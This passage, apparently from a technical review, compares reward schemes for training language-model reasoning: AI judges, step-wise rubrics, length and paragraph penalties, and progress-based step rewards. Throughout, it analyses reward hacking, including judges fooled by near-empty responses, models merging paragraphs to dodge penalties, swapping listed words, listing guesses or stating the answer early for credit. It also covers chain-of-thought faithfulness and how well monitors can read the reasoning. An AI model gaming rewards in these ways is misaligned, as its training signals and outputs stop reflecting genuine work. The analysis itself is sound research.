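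Most of that improvement came from the ordinary judgements. The same starting model accepted 12.6% of near-empty responses before fine-tuning and 1.1% after training on the 160,000 judgements alone. The truncated solutions had more effect on the worst case, the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any set of questions, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The worst case can matter more than the average during training, because a policy needs to find only one response that gets accepted.

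These tests used judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. GPT-5-mini graded strictly in Murugaboopathy and colleagues' experiment, but it was given only real solution steps, so the result doesn't show how it would score empty ones.

### Judging steps against written criteria

With a rubric, an AI judge checks a response against criteria written for the problem. This should make it harder for a policy to earn credit with filler, because a step scores only if it satisfies a criterion. The Rubrics as Rewards method adds up the judge's verdicts into one score for the whole response.

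*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with giving a whole response a single score. First, the score treats good and bad steps alike. In 1,000 solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in responses with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in those with wrong answers were right. Second, the score rewards visible effort such as checking and self-correction. After training with Rubrics as Rewards, the model got stuck rewriting and rechecking its steps in a loop in 48.1% of its responses to AIME 2025 problems, often without finishing.

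Their alternative asks the judge to say which step each criterion applies to. GPT-5 produces the criteria by solving each problem several times and comparing its successful and failed attempts. Each of the three types of criteria has a fixed number of points, split equally among the criteria of that type. Standard good practice is worth 0.8 points in total, known mistakes carry a total penalty of 1.0, and optional extras, such as a second method or a cross-check, are worth 1.0 in total.

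For the pencil problem, a rubric might have two criteria for good practice (multiplying 12 by 8, and subtracting the 20 pencils sold), one known mistake (adding 12 and 8) and one extra (checking the result). The four responses from the earlier comparison of scoring rules would get:

| Response | Good practice | Known mistake | Extra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
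| Full, correct | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Numbered, wrong | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Decorated, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike most of the counting rules, this rubric ranks both correct responses above both wrong ones. The decorated response gets no points for its five irrelevant equations. Each criterion counts only once, so repeating the check five times adds no points, and neither does an extra step that meets no criterion. The total therefore doesn't rise just because a response has more steps, as a sum of step scores would.

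Xie and colleagues rescale this total as GRPO does, comparing each step's rubric points with those for the same-numbered step across all the responses to the same problem. They add the result to the usual advantage for a correct answer, but only for the tokens in that step.

The new method improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over Rubrics as Rewards, by 3.57 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 points for Qwen3-32B. On AIME 2025, the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share that fell into loops dropped from 48.1% to 26.5%. Both looping rates come from policies trained with rubrics, so they don't show how often a policy trained only on right answers would loop.

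Xie and colleagues argue that keeping the rubric separate from the answer reward removes the incentive to game it, but their formula doesn't fully support this. When every response in a group has a wrong answer and the same formatting, rubric scores alone determine which steps training reinforces, and the rescaling again magnifies small differences. If four responses get 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 rubric points for their third step, that step in the last response gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get.

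Matching steps by number can also compare steps that serve different purposes. If one response opens by restating the question, its second step does the work of the other responses' first step but is compared with their second. A policy could benefit from moving its steps to positions where the other responses' steps score low, though it would probably take a long training run to learn this.

Longer and better-formatted answers can still score higher under these rubrics. The criteria for good practice include clear step structure and explicit derivations, and the bonus criteria reward cross-checks and alternative methods, all of which add text. The policy also has to put a numbered heading on each step to get its format reward. In the pencil example, the full response gets more than twice as many rubric points as the terse one, although both are right and the check did not change the answer.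 Rewarding checks may be justified because the habit catches errors on harder problems, but the rubric gives the points whether or not there was any doubt to resolve.

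## Rewards for brevity and for steps that help reach the answer

A reward for short reasoning is as much a surface proxy as a reward for long reasoning. A penalty proportional to length would rank the terse response first among the four pencil responses and the full response last, behind both wrong answers. A response with no reasoning would score higher than all four.

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Token Length* that accuracy can fall sharply when a reward mainly measures brevity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for extra paragraphs, and it solved 92.0% of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. When they removed the reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to 8.8%. The model trained without that reward also solved none of the AIME 2024 problems, and its responses to them averaged 542 tokens.

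Developers penalise length mainly to save computation, so the practical question is how much a model can cut before it loses something useful.

### A length penalty for correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty only when the answer is right:

```
R = 1 - α·σ((L - mean)/std)    if the answer is right
R = 0                          if the answer is wrong
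```

L is the length of the response, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct responses to the same question. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2, three correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Because α is below 1, even the longest correct response scores higher than a wrong one.

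Correct responses of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens would get the same three scores, so responses to hard problems don't score lower just because those problems need longer solutions. The rule also has no lower limit on length, so after a model has halved all its responses, the shortest one in each group still earns the same bonus.

Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under this reward is always correct in an idealised setting, where every question has a correct response and the model can learn any distribution over responses. But the shortest correct response could be a bare answer, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the policy will preserve the reasoning.

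They trained the same 7-billion-parameter distillation for 100 steps at several penalty strengths:

| α | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6% | 1,626 | 93.3% | 4,044 | 55.7% | 13,173 |
| 0 | 93.6% | 1,346 | 92.7% | 3,340 | 53.7% | 11,725 |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 813 | 92.1% | 2,824 | 51.3% | 10,893 |
| 0.2 | 88.9% | 249 | 88.3% | 1,978 | 53.3% | 9,209 |
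| 0.4 | 82.3% | 106 | 83.3% | 1,719 | 51.3% | 9,832 |

A mild penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. In the control row (α = 0), reinforcement learning shortened responses even without a penalty. On MATH-500, that accounts for 58% of the reduction in length at α = 0.1.

At α = 0.4, the model lost about 10 points on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH-500. It lost only 4 on AIME, where a difference of a few points could be chance. The loss was probably larger on easy problems because the model often gets every response to them right, so the responses differ in reward only by length. On GSM8K, the model shortened its responses by 93%.

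The penalty doesn't specifically target padding either. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote about blocks, fingers, binary numbers, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms before answering 2. After training with α = 0.4, it wrote three sentences of reasoning, and the first still restated that both numbers were 1.

### Why some length penalties cause a collapse

Arora and Zanette don't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does. Suppose every response in a group is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so after the division the shortest response gets an advantage of:

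```
(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73
```

The strength α cancels, just as the weight λ of a small bonus does in a uniform group. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so the cancellation matters in practice.

In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline when they combined standard GRPO with a length penalty from the developers of the Kimi models. As responses shortened, validation accuracy fell from about 82% to 74%.

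In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimisation causes such losses and that the penalty itself can be very simple. Their penalty just truncates long responses. They normalise rewards over the whole batch, which avoids magnifying small differences within one group, and change the clipping limit and the sampling of questions. This cut output length by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared.

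Timing may matter as well. Ahmadi and colleagues also gave their bonus for reasoning of 30 words or fewer only to right answers, but it applied before the model had learned to solve the problems, and it made the model collapse. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) starts penalising length only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and penalises only right responses that are much longer than the shortest right one. Responses became 40% shorter on logic problems, where performance rose by 14 points, and 33% shorter in mathematics with no loss of performance. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) still calls it an open question why penalties limited to right answers resist collapse.

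### Counting paragraphs instead of tokens

With enough training, a token penalty can remove a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested ShorterBetter, a method that treats the shortest correct response in a group as ideal and penalises longer ones. Performance on MATH-500 was stable for about 200 training steps and then declined. The 7-billion-parameter model was still shortening its responses after 600 steps, and it eventually wrote only a blank line between its reasoning tags.

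Their alternative, Step Pruner, counts paragraphs, which it identifies by the blank lines between them:

```
R = c - 0.01·max(0, S - S*)
```

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is the number of paragraphs, and S* is the smallest number in any right response to the question. If S* is 20, a right response with 50 paragraphs scores 0.70. A wrong response can lose points for extra paragraphs but gains none for being short, and training skips questions where every response is wrong. Unlike Arora and Zanette's rule, this one can score a right answer below a wrong one. With S* still at 20, a right response with 130 paragraphs would score −0.10, while a wrong response with ten would score 0.

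The trained 7-billion-parameter model was much more concise at similar accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Tokens before | Accuracy after | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 14,839 | 50.0% | 4,502 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 8,195 | 51.5% | 3,925 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 4,053 | 92.0% | 1,353 |
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 508 | 89.0% | 344 |

With a token penalty in place of the paragraph penalty, accuracy was only 64.2% on MATH-500 and 66.6% on GSM8K. But the two penalties weren't equally strong, so the comparison doesn't show that paragraphs are the better unit. At 0.001 points per token, the token penalty deducts 0.04 points for an extra 40-token paragraph, four times as much as the paragraph penalty does.

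Paragraph counts are also easy to game, because deleting the blank lines turns 50 paragraphs into one without removing a word. Early in training, the model wrote fewer paragraphs and its responses became shorter. Later it merged steps into longer paragraphs, so the penalty kept shrinking while the total length levelled off.

Wu and colleagues respond by ending training once the total token count stops falling. This is a useful warning sign because the reward doesn't depend on token count, and merging paragraphs can't lower that count. Stopping early doesn't remove the incentive to merge, though, which would persist in a longer run. With a penalty of 0.1 per paragraph, merging began early and the final responses were longer. Penalties from 0.0001 to 0.01 led to similar lengths, as expected from the cancellation in GRPO when every answer in a group is correct.

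To justify using paragraphs as a measure of reasoning steps, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 to count the steps in 2,000 responses from the original model. Its counts had a correlation of 0.66 with the paragraph counts. However, the researchers told Gemini in the prompt how paragraphs were separated and that short ones should still count, which probably pushed its count toward the number of paragraphs. They also measured the correlation on a model that was not rewarded for merging paragraphs.

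### Counting "wait" as a cost

Chen, Min and colleagues tested a reward for using reflective words, whereas Step-GRPO discourages them. It treats a list of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as boundaries between steps, and a correct response gets a higher reward if it contains fewer of them than the average correct response to the same question. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing "Hold on" instead, if that phrase isn't on the list.

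During training, the method also makes the model produce a tentative answer at each listed word, and ends the response there if the model is confident enough in that answer. On six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1% with 32% fewer tokens. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO was more accurate than this method (66.1% against 63.2%).

In a test on three of the benchmarks, removing the word-count reward increased Qwen3-8B's token use by 15% and lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 75.3%. The reward does seem to save tokens, but the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that it improves reasoning.

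### Whether shorter reasoning still explains the answer

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its reasoning still reveals why it chose its answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using three models trained with a hard token limit, a target length in the prompt, or Kimi's group-relative length penalty.

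They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions. If the predictions are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the reasoning adds 12 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 30%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Qwen3-4B, the group-relative penalty cut the reasoning by 75% and lowered the score from 32.7% to 23.0%. The same penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% but raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning isn't always less informative.

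Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently, which makes them harder to predict regardless of what their reasoning contains. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range. After training with a target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for those patients and in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor.

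Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning whether another model that reads only the reasoning can detect that a user's views or a misleading hint changed the answer. Compression mostly preserved monitorability, because mentioning such an influence can take a single sentence, but very heavy compression could reduce it.

### Paying for progress toward the answer

Length penalties and paragraph counts treat a decisive step and an empty one alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead measure how much each step helps the model predict the correct answer. Their method, SWAP, cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step k, it computes ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer at that point. The step's pay is:

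```
Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k - best earlier ℓ)
```

The best earlier value includes ℓ₀, which the method computes before any reasoning. Suppose the values are −3.0, −2.0, −2.0, −2.4 and −0.5. If the answer is a single token, the table also gives its probability:

| Point in the response | Log-probability | Probability | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | −3.0 | 5% | |
| After step 1 | −2.0 | 14% | 1.0 |
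| After step 2 | −2.0 | 14% | 0 |
| After step 3 | −2.4 | 9% | 0 |
| After step 4 | −0.5 | 61% | 1.5 |

The fourth step raises the log-probability by 1.9 but receives a reward of only 1.5, because the first 0.4 recovers what step 3 lost. Jiang and colleagues' reflection reward lacks this protection. Under SWAP, the total reward always equals the highest log-probability reached minus the starting one, or 2.5 in this example. Repeating a step can't raise the total unless it makes the correct answer more likely.

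SWAP also has a length penalty for responses longer than the median right response. A response 50% over the median loses 0.5 points in total, and the steps share this loss according to how little they helped:

```
step's share ∝ exp(-(ℓ_k - ℓ_(k-1))/τ)
```

With τ = 1, the four steps would lose 0.06, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.02. Step 3, which made the right answer less likely, would lose the most. The method rescales the results, adds up the rewards of the current and later steps for each token, and combines this sum with the usual advantage for a right answer. The step rewards affect training only when the final answer is right.

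### Paying for a higher chance of success

In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) measure progress by making the model answer early. Their method, VSRM, splits the reasoning at words such as "so", "but" and "wait". At each cut, it closes the reasoning block and has the model write five answers. A step's reward is the change in the share of correct answers from one cut to the next.

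Many steps don't change that share immediately, so the method looks up to four steps ahead for the next change. It multiplies the reward by 0.7 for each step of distance. If the success rates at five successive cuts are 20%, 20%, 20%, 80% and 60%, the steps between them earn:

| Step | Change in success | Reward with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
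| 3 | +0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

Without lookahead, the rewards add up to 0.4, the difference between the last success rate and the first. Idle steps can't change that total. With lookahead, the total is 1.11, because the two idle steps also get credit for the later gain. Four idle steps before the same gain would bring it to 1.46. In principle, a policy could therefore earn more reward by adding padding just before a step that raises the success rate. It would have to place the padding carefully, because idle steps before a fall in success lose reward in the same way.

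The training results show no sign that this happened. Across six benchmarks, responses averaged 4,502 tokens with lookahead and 5,820 without it. Accuracy was also slightly higher with lookahead, at 46.2% compared with 45.5%.

### Accuracy and length under the two step rewards

Both methods roughly halved the length of responses from the DeepSeek distillations. The table averages six benchmarks for each method, except that Li and colleagues used five for Qwen3-14B. The benchmarks differ between the papers, so the table doesn't show which method is better:

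| Method and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP, DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 42.3% | 46.5% | 9,988 | 4,367 |
| SWAP, DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 57.8% | 59.5% | 11,733 | 5,872 |
| SWAP, Qwen3-14B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 8,325 | 4,324 |
| VSRM, DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 45.7% | 46.2% | 9,127 | 4,502 |
| VSRM, DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 7,486 | 4,258 |
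| VSRM, DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 53.5% | 53.2% | 5,981 | 4,331 |

The VSRM rows are for training with PPO. DeepScaleR had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which may be why it had less to cut.

The step rewards account for less of the accuracy gain than they appear to in the table. Ordinary GRPO brought Qwen3-14B to 77.4% accuracy, almost the same as SWAP, but used 6,975 tokens per response instead of 4,324. On the smallest model, SWAP clearly did better than a reward for right answers with an ordinary length penalty, which gave 42.6% accuracy and 5,146 tokens. But spreading SWAP's length penalty evenly over the steps lowered accuracy only from 46.5% to 46.3%. Aiming the penalty at unhelpful steps mainly reduced token use, by about 21%.

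Yue and colleagues also evaluated models trained with Arora and Zanette's much simpler penalty. On the same six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter version matched VSRM's average accuracy of 46.2% but used 5,765 tokens, compared with VSRM's 4,502. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was again almost equal, and VSRM's responses were 24% shorter. The step reward therefore produced shorter responses than the simpler penalty at about the same accuracy, but it required considerable extra computation.

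### What the step rewards need and what they miss

Both methods need the right answer during training. SWAP uses the answer's text to compute probabilities, and VSRM uses the answer to check the early answers. Li and colleagues adapt their method to programming by using parts of a solution that a program can verify, but they exclude tasks without clear target answers. A proof or a piece of advice would need another signal of progress, such as a learned judge, which could bring back the biases of learned scorers.

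SWAP needs much less extra computation than VSRM. SWAP scores the answer after at most 25 steps, without generating new text. VSRM cuts a typical response in 10 to 20 places, so it generates 50 to 100 additional answers per response, of up to 768 tokens each. A training step took about 20 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards.

Sampling only five answers per cut also makes VSRM's rewards noisy. If the model has a 50% chance of success both before and after an empty step, the two samples will contain different numbers of correct answers about 75% of the time, so the step will get a reward or a penalty by chance. These errors average out over many responses, but they slow learning.

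A more systematic problem is that stating the answer can count as progress. In the pencil problem, a model might open with "The answer is 76" and then work it out. If that opening raises the log-probability from −3.0 to −0.1, SWAP gives the opening a reward of 2.9 and the derivation almost none. The derivation also incurs most of any length penalty, so training would tend to remove it. VSRM has the same weakness, since the model can repeat 76 when it has to answer early.

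A model could also earn reward under SWAP by listing guesses. If "It could be 0, 10, 76 or 96" gives each option a probability of 25%, the log-probability of 76 rises from −3.0 to −1.4, so the list receives a reward of 1.6, more than the first real step in the worked example. The reward counts only if the response ends with the right answer, but a model that is often right could add such a list to most of its responses.

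One way to look for this is to delete statements of the answer from the reasoning and measure again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) ran this check on a different reward, one for reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's behaviour. Removing copies of the final answer hardly affected the measured monitorability, so copying didn't explain that reward's success. The same check on SWAP would show how much of its reward depends on the derivation.

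The opposite error is to give no reward for useful work. Suppose a model tries a substitution and rules it out after finding a contradiction. The right answer may be no more likely than before, in which case the step gets a reward of 0 under SWAP and a large share of any length penalty. This is often reasonable, since Feng and colleagues found that abandoned attempts can mislead a model. But on a hard problem, ruling out the obvious approach may lead the model to the right one.

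Both methods partly compensate by passing credit backwards. SWAP adds later rewards to earlier tokens, and VSRM uses lookahead. Neither mechanism distinguishes a step that made a later gain possible from one that merely came before it, so restating the question just before a gain gets the same credit as ruling out a false path at the same point.

Li and colleagues tested whether their scores identify steps that matter. They deleted single steps from 570 correct responses and had the model write new continuations. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points when they deleted high-scoring steps, 5.5 points when they deleted random steps and 1.3 points when they deleted low-scoring steps. This supports cutting low-scoring steps first. The experiment doesn't test resistance to padding, because every step came from a model that hadn't been optimized to raise the score. A padding test would insert filler into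 a fixed solution and recompute its reward.

Based on its formula, SWAP should resist filler that forms a whole step and doesn't affect the answer's probability. Filler inside a useful step is harder to catch. If 50 tokens of a 350-token step make the answer much more likely, the other 300 also get the step's high score and protection from the length penalty. Smaller steps would expose more of this filler, but when Li and colleagues scored individual sentences, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 79.3%.
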